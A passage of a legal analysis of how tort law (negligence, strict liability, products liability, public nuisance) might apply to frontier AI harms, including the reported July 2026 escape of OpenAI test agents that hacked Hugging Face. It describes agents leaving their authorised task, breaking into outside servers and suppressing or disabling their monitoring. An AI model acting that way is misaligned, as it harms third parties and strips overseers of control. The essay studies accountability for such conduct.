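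Climate claimants have struggled with this limit from the start. Selling oil and burning coal were lawful, ordinary and often licensed, and claimants found it hard to identify a precaution that an emitter had failed to take, other than producing less. The Dutch appeal court accepted that Shell had a duty to cut its emissions but could not say by how much.

After an escape like the one in July 2026, a claimant can be much more specific than climate claimants can, because there are test results, internal warnings and a detailed record of what the agents did. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts use an agent's logs as the main evidence of where it left its authorised task. Yao is mainly concerned with dividing blame between developers and users. In a test with no user, the logs would be most useful for showing when staff could have noticed the escape and stopped it. The claimant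 has this advantage only if the complaint is about a particular test or release. A claimant who said that a developer was negligent to build such capable models at all would, like the climate claimants, be attacking a lawful business without an agreed measure of how much is too much.

### Two extensions, tried on an escaped agent

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because it applies generally. A frontier model can serve as a tutor, a programmer or a salesman, and it can do harm without anyone selling it, so rules written for particular products or relationships will miss much of the harm. Negligence also takes account of a model's benefits to other people, which he thinks strict liability would suppress. For example, a developer that is liable only for unjustified answers has less reason to make its model refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine. But he accepts that existing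 doctrine has gaps and proposes two changes that judges could make without legislation.

The first widens the duty of care. If a carelessly tested sales agent defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan says, existing law gives its developer no duty to protect strangers from financial loss, just as the owner of an escaped parrot has no such duty to a listener who loses money because of its chatter about share prices. He would give developers a duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. His closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let the victim of a banker's fraud sue the bank for careless supervision although the loss was purely financial. Unlike a bank, which only hires its staff, a developer creates its agent and the agent's tendencies.

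Under this duty, Hugging Face could recover for its staff's time without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a human does it, and Ramakrishnan suggests borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to define the wrong. A court would have to treat losing control of an agent like releasing it, which should not be difficult. A stronger objection is that Congress required intentional access and barred claims under the Act for negligently designed software. A judge might hesitate to create a claim by analogy to the Act when Congress refused to allow one under it.

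The wider duty would help the victims of the power outage much less. The electricity company could recover its own financial losses, because the agent attacked it directly. The idle factories and shops were harmed only indirectly, and it is far from clear that each of them could sue even a human saboteur who did not know of them. Ramakrishnan takes the fear of indeterminate liability seriously and proposes no general duty to prevent economic loss. Most of the $26 billion would probably remain unrecoverable.

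Ramakrishnan's second proposal would let a jury infer that a developer was careless from a clear malfunction alone, without an expert to say what went wrong. Judges could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful in a human, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it had taken care. The proposal extends the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which applies to kinds of accident that ordinarily result from negligence. His practical reason is that claimants may struggle to find experts. Most of the relevant knowledge is inside the laboratories, and many independent testers used to work there, may still own shares and depend on the companies for access to their models.

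An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a stranger has malfunctioned on either definition, but whether the escape is good evidence of carelessness depends on how common carelessness is. In the power-outage example, developers that skip the precaution cause outages five times as often as developers that take it. If half of all developers skip it, they cause five in six outages, and the jury's inference of carelessness is usually right. If only one in ten skips it, almost two thirds of outages come from developers that took the precaution, and the inference is usually wrong.

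Inferring negligence from the harm itself is safer when a chatbot encourages suicide, since ordinary testing should reveal that tendency. After the first few escapes by AI systems through previously unknown software flaws, nobody will know how often such escapes also happen to careful developers. Letting the jury infer negligence while allowing the developer to rebut the inference seems a sensible compromise, because the developer holds the records that could show whether it was careful. Reversing the burden of proof would be harder to justify until there is more experience. The claimant hardly needs the inference where the records are already public, as many are for the Hugging Face incident.

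### The incentive not to look

A developer that investigates its models carefully also creates evidence for people who may sue it. A test that reveals a danger can help a claimant prove causation, and it shows that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. This gives developers an incentive not to look, which Ramakrishnan considers a serious flaw in using tort law to govern frontier AI. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same incentive, but regulators can make them test and report. Society depends on AI developers to discover dangers that few outsiders can study, and Ramakrishnan thinks comparable regulation of them is largely missing. The incentive to avoid creating evidence can also affect how a company releases a model. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a later cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker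 used, whereas a model run on the company's own servers leaves a log.

One reply is that careful testing is also a developer's best defence. When the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before and after release. A court can also treat a failure to test as negligent in itself, so avoiding tests does not reliably protect a developer from liability. Lawsuits also reveal information that companies would rather keep private. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch one day before a Google model. No court has yet decided whether that is true, but the allegation gives the parties a reason to examine internal records that outsiders would not otherwise see.

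In American courts, a claimant generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. OpenAI can therefore improve its monitoring without conceding that the old monitoring was careless. However, many courts still admit the company's investigation of what went wrong, which may discourage honesty in the document where the public most needs it.

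Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for and disclose the harm they caused, or that never employed independent evaluators. For the worst catastrophes, he would consider making directors personally liable if they had not used such evaluators. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate, with outsiders checking the work before anyone is hurt. His doubt is reasonable, because extra damages deter only a company that expects a claimant to find out what happened. They would work better for an AI system's escape that leaves evidence on a victim's servers than for a danger that a developer could have discovered in its own laboratory but chose not to test for.

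## Claiming strict liability

In the power-outage example, a developer that took the $20 million precaution could still lose control of its agent. A hospital patient injured in that outage would probably lose a negligence claim because the developer had been careful, so she would need a form of strict liability to recover damages. She could argue that testing the agent was an abnormally dangerous activity, that the agent was a defective product, or that a developer should be liable for its agents' actions as an employer is for its employees'.

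### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for dangerous activities comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to seal old mine shafts beneath it. The water burst through and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped, and this was not a natural use of the land.

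British judges have narrowed the *Rylands* rule so much that it would rarely help claimants, even when an AI agent escapes a test environment, which seems similar to the escape of water in that case. In *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to exceptional dangers and to damage to land or rights over land, so the injured patient could not use it. Australia's highest court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

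The rule has had more success in the United States. Most courts there use the six factors in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977). *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies these factors to AI. A claimant does not need all six, but one alone is not enough. The Third Restatement replaces them with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under the six factors, a strict liability claim is much stronger for testing a dangerous model than for releasing a chatbot.

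| Factor | Testing an agent that can hack | A released chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Small chance of a disaster | Small chance in each conversation, but millions of users |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Serious, but usually to one person at a time |
| Care cannot remove the risk | Disputed, since isolation removes much of it | Disputed, since testing and monitoring remove much of it |
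| Not in common usage | Yes, few companies do it | No |
| Unsuitable place | Yes, if the machines can reach the internet | No |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed, since tests also reveal dangers | Probably not |

Training belongs with testing if the developer lets the model act on a computer while it learns.

Common usage is the clearest difference. The Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity and gas supply as common, even though few companies provide them, because the wires and pipes reach most homes. Chatbots are now common in much the same way. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as well, which would make it harder to call their development uncommon. But the Second Restatement treats the use of explosives as uncommon because comparatively few people do it, even though many firms blast rock. Frontier testing could spread to dozens of companies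 and still be uncommon in this sense.

Climate claimants are very unlikely to succeed under this doctrine. Burning petrol is so common that a court could hardly call it abnormal, however much damage it caused.

The factor about reasonable care is the greatest obstacle in a case about testing. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. OpenAI's admission that its later monitoring would have given warning of the Hugging Face break-in is useful evidence of negligence, but it weakens a strict liability claim because it suggests that ordinary care would have been enough. A claimant can still plead both theories.

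She could answer that the relevant risk is the one that remains after reasonable care. In the power-outage example, that is a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of $4 billion in death, injury and property damage. The Second Restatement's commentary allows a judge to consider the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood, so this risk might qualify for strict liability. But the expected harm is only $800,000 a year, and a large trucking company probably causes more than that even with careful drivers.

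The claimant would also have to prove how likely advanced AI is to cause harm even when its developers are careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI with blasting and handling nuclear waste. Long experience shows that blasting throws debris in unexpected directions even when the crew is careful, but nobody has a comparable record for careful AI developers. Even a successful claim would cover only physical harm, not the $26 billion in lost business or the time Hugging Face's staff spent on the clean-up.

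### Whether strict liability would make AI safer

Because existing doctrine leaves room for doubt, much of the debate is about what the rule should be. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) considers strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI as one of several changes to the law, together with punitive damages for near misses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to blasting or keeping a pet tiger, activities where people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. He mainly argues that developers understand their systems' weaknesses better than regulators do, and will make better use of that understanding if they have to pay for all the harm. Under negligence, a developer that has followed best practice has little reason to delay a model, even if best practice is inadequate, whereas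 strict liability might lead it to wait until someone invents better safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) promotes a model bill for strict liability and describes catastrophic AI failure as a risk the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous. This overstates the case, because courts have not yet applied the doctrine to frontier AI.

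Henson relies on a comparison with nuclear power, whose developers also admitted that they did not fully understand what their technology could do. Her worked example, however, is a tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted each patient's future costs instead of medical needs. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Researchers told the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in data on 3.7 million patients and worked with them on a version that reduced the bias by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as a risk that care cannot remove. But if changing what the tool predicted could remove most of the bias, a negligence claim looks workable.

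She also proposes dropping the common-usage and place factors, partly because people often don't know when AI is making decisions about them and so cannot have accepted the risk. That is a fair point about hospital patients. But without the common-usage factor, it would be hard to explain why driving is not abnormally dangerous, since it kills about 40,000 Americans a year, some of them when no one was careless.

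Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although the same lessons help thousands of honest students. Developers would respond by making their models less useful. He points to vaccines, which some manufacturers probably stopped making because of the liability risk.

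Weil replies that if the benefits exceed the risks, customers will pay enough to cover the risks, and he would subsidise benefits to people other than the customers. Ramakrishnan doubts subsidies would work. A developer with a large general grant would still lose money each time its model gave an answer that someone might misuse, so the subsidy would have to reward particular answers, and no government could easily run such a scheme.

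A narrower rule would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. It would exclude the programming tutor, but courts would find it hard to decide which other models it covers. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify and one that finds flaws in simple code does not, but many models fall between them. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of guns and other dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them.

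Most of these objections concern released models. When a model escapes from a test, no customer has misused it, there is no useful answer that the developer might have withheld, and the developer itself is running the dangerous activity. Strict liability might lead developers to test less. This is a serious worry because the public benefits from tests that reveal a model's dangers, but releasing a powerful model without testing it would plainly be negligent.

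Economists usually defend strict liability by arguing that negligence controls how carefully people act but not how often. If a developer runs a hacking test 10,000 times when 100 would do, it greatly increases the chance of an escape, but a court might examine only the safeguards on each run. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for harm from any run, however careful, which gives it a reason to run fewer tests. Ramakrishnan answers that a court could just as well call many such choices careless. A jury could probably see that running 9,900 pointless tests was careless, but it would find it much harder to say how many useful tests were too many.

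Strict liability could also strengthen the incentive to hide evidence, since proof that a model caused the harm would be nearly enough to win. In negligence, a claimant can at least argue that it was careless to publish a model in a way that makes such proof hard to find. But strict liability might also encourage franker discussion within companies, because private discussions of rejected precautions would matter less, although they would still matter for punitive damages.

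Finally, Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. A company worth less than $1 trillion loses everything whether its model does $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. Negligence does give it a reason, because a company that took care might owe nothing.

The power-outage example gives a less dramatic result. Suppose the developer were liable for the whole $30 billion but could pay only its $10 billion in assets. The precaution would cut its average yearly payments from $10 million to $2 million under strict liability and to zero under negligence. Negligence therefore gives the stronger incentive, by $2 million a year, but neither rule would persuade a developer interested only in money to spend $20 million on the precaution.

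*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that the rules should vary with the use of AI and the kind of harm, and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises strict liability across the board. They are probably right not to look for a single rule, because strict liability is much easier to defend for an agent that escapes from a dangerous test than for a chatbot that gives bad advice.

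### Defective products

Products liability law may suit released chatbots better. It makes sellers liable for defects in manufacture, design or warnings. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, which is a flaw in one unit, such as a badly welded car. Since all copies of a model are normally identical, claimants will usually have to challenge the design or the warnings, and the tests for those defects are often close to negligence.

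Plaintiffs must first show that software is a product, and courts are divided on whether it is. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California accepted that some features of social media platforms could be products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major ruling on chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging negligence, deceptive practices, defective design and failure to warn. The defects she listed included the lack of a proper age check and of a way to exclude indecent content.

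In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The defendants also argued that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because she thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product.

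In January 2026, before the case reached trial, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's decision, made on the assumption that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow it.

If the case had continued, a jury might have had to apply one of two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Few parents expect an app to encourage a child's suicide, so this test suits cases like Garcia's. It is much less helpful to people harmed by someone else's use of a product. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertiliser they believed the bombers had used. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their claim because they could not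 show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The victims of a cyberattack could lose for the same reason if the AI model did exactly what the hacker wanted.

The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits and usually depends on whether a safer design was feasible. California's version favors claimants because, once they prove that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The test works well for a missing age check but less well for a model's hidden tendencies, because these come from training rather than direct design, and a careful developer finds them by testing. Ramakrishnan fears that questions about design would distract jurors from how well the company tested and monitored its model.

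Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies a different difficulty, which arises from the rule that a malfunction can prove a defect. A conventional safety device that meets its specification has not malfunctioned, even if someone is hurt. But an AI safety measure often has an open-ended goal such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction, however good the system is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on measures that reduce harm.

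Sellers must also warn of foreseeable dangers that users would not otherwise recognise. Honolulu's 2020 suit against oil companies includes a strict-liability claim of this kind, while Boulder's mainly uses nuisance and trespass. Hawaii's highest court let Honolulu's case continue in 2023, but it ruled on jurisdiction and federal law, not on whether the companies' warnings were inadequate. A warning on a chatbot might help a parent who reads it, but it could not help a shop that loses power because of an AI agent its owner has never heard of.

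### Models that nobody has sold

Products liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. OpenAI was using the agents in its own tests when they broke into Hugging Face, and it had not supplied them to anyone for that purpose, so the break-in probably falls outside the doctrine even if every model is a product. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap for stolen and privately lent models, though negligence covers them.

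Courts have extended strict product liability before, for instance to companies that lease goods. Extending it to internal use would be a bigger step, because no one would have distributed a product. It could also have an odd side effect if courts stopped requiring a commercial motive. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app might have to pay for the developer's mistakes.

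A product claim can damage a negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that if a jury found no defect in a car's design, it could not also find that the company had designed the car negligently. A claimant whose main complaint is about monitoring or containment should therefore keep it separate from any challenge to the model's design.

### Europe's directive

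The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still deciding. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts consider the product's ability to learn after its release when assessing this.

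The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but presumptions make this easier. A court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link as well. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

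Garcia's claim would have been much easier under these rules. The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also removes the option member states had to set a cap, of €70 million or more, on a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. A company cannot reduce what it owes a victim by showing that a hacker also contributed to the harm.

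The directive would do little for most victims of the power outage. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot recover purely financial loss or damage to property used exclusively for work, so the factories and shops would get nothing. An injured patient could claim in principle, but a company has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. That might include a developer's use of its own model in its business there, but it would not include a test run in California.

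### Treating an agent like an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs even if it chose and supervised them carefully, and some scholars would extend it to AI. The Hugging Face incident is a good case for the extension, because an employee who broke into a company to complete a hacking task would probably be acting within the scope of the job. Ramakrishnan shows the doctrine's limits with an example that falls outside that scope, a shopping agent that defrauds a stranger while buying party supplies.

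Vicarious liability is a weak basis for these claims because it transfers responsibility for someone else's tort, and an AI agent cannot commit a tort. It is not a legal person, so it owes no duties. British courts have extended the doctrine well beyond ordinary employment. In *Cox v. Ministry of Justice* (2016), the government had to pay for the negligence of a prisoner who worked in a prison kitchen, but the prisoner, unlike an AI agent, was a legal person who could be negligent.

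A court or legislature could treat an AI agent as if it were a person for this purpose. Ramakrishnan thinks this would be fairly simple for deliberate wrongs, because an agent that pursues a goal can be said to intend what it does. Since hacking is a deliberate wrong, the rule could also meet the knowledge requirement in anti-hacking statutes. It could also make developers pay for fraud victims' financial losses, which negligence law usually doesn't cover.

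Deciding whether an AI agent was careless would be much harder. A court might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but once most doctors use the same model, the court would largely be comparing the model with itself. For a general-purpose agent, there may be no suitable human comparison.

The rule could also produce perverse results. Suppose a user tells one of a company's chatbots that she is suicidal, and a week later a second chatbot, which has no record of that conversation, tells her where to find tall buildings. The second chatbot may have behaved reasonably given the information it had, in which case the company would escape vicarious liability. It would be more sensible to ask whether the company should have connected the two conversations. The company is already liable for the carelessness of its engineers, because they are employees, but a claimant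 relying on that liability has to prove negligence.

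## Public nuisance and suing before a catastrophe

Damages would not be enough for the worst AI catastrophes. The developer in the power-outage example could pay only a third of the loss, and after human extinction no one would be left to compensate. Claimants who fear such harm want a court order before it happens, and several have turned to public nuisance to get one. Its characteristic remedy is abatement, a court-ordered end to the nuisance, which public officials can seek without having suffered a loss themselves.

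### What makes a nuisance public

Public nuisance began in medieval England as an offence against the king, committed by blocking his highways or building on his land. Most American courts now follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which defines public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public.

The claimant must first identify a public right, such as the right to use a road or to breathe clean air in the street. Private injuries do not become a public nuisance simply because many people suffer them. The interference with that right must also be unreasonable, which usually means that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. Many courts require the defendant to have controlled whatever caused the harm, but California's courts require only that the defendant created or helped create the nuisance. Finally, the claimant must prove that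 the defendant's conduct caused the interference.

A state's attorney general can normally sue over a public nuisance, and in California district attorneys and many local governments' lawyers can too. A private person can sue only over an injury different in kind from everyone else's. An English judge in the 1530s gave the example of a rider who falls into a ditch dug across the highway. Hugging Face would probably meet this test for the July break-in, but a person who only fears the next one would not.

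A danger can be a nuisance before it hurts anyone. In *R v. Lister* (1857), an English court upheld the conviction of merchants who kept large quantities of naphtha, a highly flammable liquid, in a London warehouse. The prosecutor did not have to prove that there had been a fire. The Restatement gives the storage of explosives as a similar example. A claimant can therefore argue that a badly contained AI test is already a nuisance. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued for a narrower rule in an earlier case, saying that nuisance claims do not cover "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product". That argument suits a chatbot better than a test, because no customer is using a product during a test.

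### From cigarettes to opioids

Public nuisance dealt with problems such as blocked roads and bad smells before American states used it against the makers of harmful products. In 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, with nuisance among its claims, and other states followed. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. The settlement made nuisance look like a powerful claim, although no appeal court had approved its use against cigarettes and a federal judge in Texas had dismissed that state's nuisance claim in 1997.

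The first big test on appeal involved lead paint, which damages children's brains when they swallow flakes or dust. A Rhode Island jury found three companies liable for public nuisance in 2006, but the state's highest court reversed the verdict. It held that a child's right not to be poisoned by lead paint at home was not a public right, and that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children.

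California's courts disagreed. *People v. ConAgra*, which began in 2000, covered ten cities and counties. In 2014 a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find and remove lead paint in homes. The appeals court upheld their liability in 2017 because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. It found no evidence of such promotion after 1950, so it limited the fund to older houses. The trial court then reduced the sum to $409 million. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, about a quarter of the original award.

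Thousands of local governments then used the same theory against companies that made, distributed or dispensed opioid painkillers. The industry agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion, but two state supreme courts rejected the claim. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held in 2021 that nuisance law did not extend to making and marketing a lawful product, and that Johnson & Johnson could not control its product after selling it. The Ohio Supreme Court held in 2024 that the state's product liability statute had abolished common-law nuisance claims based on the sale of products.

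| Case | Conduct at issue | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tobacco suits (1994–1998) | Selling and marketing cigarettes | Settled | At least $206 billion from the main settlement |
| *Rhode Island v. Lead Industries* (2008) | Selling lead pigment | Verdict reversed | None |
| *People v. ConAgra* (2017) | Promoting lead paint for homes despite knowing the danger | Largely upheld | $1.15 billion awarded, $305 million paid |
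| *Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021) | Marketing opioids | Judgment reversed | $465 million award cancelled |
| Ohio counties v. pharmacy chains (2024) | Dispensing opioids | Statute bars the claim | Award of about $650 million lost its legal basis |

These results depended mostly on the state in which the claimant sued, because courts disagree about whether nuisance covers products at all. The scale of the suffering does not explain them, since it was enormous in every case. In California, where nuisance can cover products, the claimants won by proving that the companies had knowingly promoted a dangerous use. The remedy they sought also resembled abatement, because a contractor can remove the paint from a particular house. In Oklahoma, the trial judge had spread the money across 21 government programmes, and the higher court objected that this would pay for public services without stopping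 any nuisance.

A claimant can avoid much of this dispute by suing over a developer's test of an AI agent. A developer that runs an agent on its own machines controls it, at least at the start, and has sold nothing, so the claim resembles the old cases about factories and warehouses. Claims about released chatbots are more like the opioid cases. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General asked a court to abate ChatGPT as a public nuisance, and OpenAI can use the Oklahoma ruling against that claim.

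### California v. OpenAI

California sued on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, with one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta appears to treat the safe use of internet-connected computers as the public right at stake. He argues that governments, businesses and individuals should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

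OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company interferes with that company's private property. Bonta answers that there have been many incidents and many kinds of victim. He alleges further attacks on databases of computer code, public-information websites and a foreign government's health records. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

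The figure of 80 counts events that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. Some may have affected nobody outside OpenAI. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. Until the parties exchange more evidence, nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the events threatened the public.

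California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing. With the word "unsafe," California asks the judge to weigh only the missing safeguards. OpenAI will want the judge to weigh the value of testing as a whole, including its value in revealing dangers before a model's release.

The state also has evidence that the problem continued after July. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This may help California more than any argument about whether the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, because a judge deciding whether to order abatement is mainly concerned with what OpenAI will do next. Even Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI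 over Hugging Face hack*, and a jury in a negligence case might give that remark some weight.

The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the maximum penalties would total $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack instead would raise that to about $88 million. Given OpenAI's size, a court-ordered change to its testing would affect the company more than either sum.

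OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. If those measures work, the state has less to abate. No court had ruled on any of this by 17 November.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

Four days before California filed its claim, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court, asking for much more than California did. The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

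The plaintiffs want an order that would forbid each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best one on 12 November 2026. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary on the complaint. In passages quoted by Common Dreams in *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies admit to "catastrophic risks to the public" and have "no realistic plan" to prevent them. They call this "insane" and "blatantly illegal".

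The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, and they use public nuisance to show that the companies' practices are unlawful or unfair. This may let them avoid the rule that a private person needs a special injury to sue over a public nuisance. The companies will object that California's Civil Code allows such a suit when there is a special injury "but not otherwise", and that relabelling the claim should not avoid that limit. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to get around a rule that actually bars a suit, but can use it where another statute merely fails to provide for one. The nonprofits' nuisance theory therefore depends partly on whether the Civil Code bars their suit or merely fails to provide for it, and it is harder to establish that the Code merely fails to provide for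 it.

They also say the companies violated California's policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The most obvious expression of that policy is SB 53, which is mainly a reporting law. The legislature could have told developers to stop building more powerful models, but it plainly expected them to continue. A judge might still order a particular safeguard without contradicting SB 53, but an order to stop would be hard to reconcile with it.

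Freezing each company at its current level would also preserve the leaders' advantage over slower companies, and developers outside the suit could keep advancing. The Irreplaceable Education Fund believes a pause need not weaken the United States in its competition with China if Washington negotiates an agreement with Beijing, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*.

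### Standing to sue over a future harm

A claimant in federal court needs a concrete, personal injury that is either actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to help remedy it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state met these requirements even though most of the harm from climate change lay in the future. Sea levels had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century, and Massachusetts owned coastal land that was already disappearing. The majority also wrote that "[t]he risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", which AI claimants will almost certainly quote.

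The court became stricter in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad, and some had spent money to avoid this. The majority held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that a "substantial risk" had been enough in some cases. It also held that the spending did not give the plaintiffs standing, because otherwise people could obtain standing by paying to avoid a danger that was not imminent. A company that sued in federal court after improving its defences against escaped AI agents would face the same objection.

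*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is more useful to a plaintiff who wants an injunction. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and only those people could recover damages, because the others had faced a risk that never materialised. But the court said a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support a claim for an injunction, so a person who cannot recover damages for exposure to an AI danger might still ask a court to end the danger.

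In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a federal district judge in Hawaii applied these rules to AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate there, had sued OpenAI that year for public nuisance and defective design, seeking to keep its products out of the state until it adopted comprehensive safety measures. The judge quoted a California judge who had reminded earlier plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". She dismissed Hunt's complaint because the harms he described were things that AI "could" or "may" do, and because they would not affect him, even with his expertise, differently from other residents.

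The judge was also not persuaded that the order would help, since other companies could keep offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which regulating American cars would have solved only part of the problem. She replied that Congress had given Massachusetts a right to challenge the agency, which relaxed the usual requirements, and that no statute gave Hunt such a right. The nonprofits have partly met the objection about other companies by naming five developers, though naming a developer outside the court's reach would not help. Hunt amended his complaint and asked again for an order. In October 2025 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

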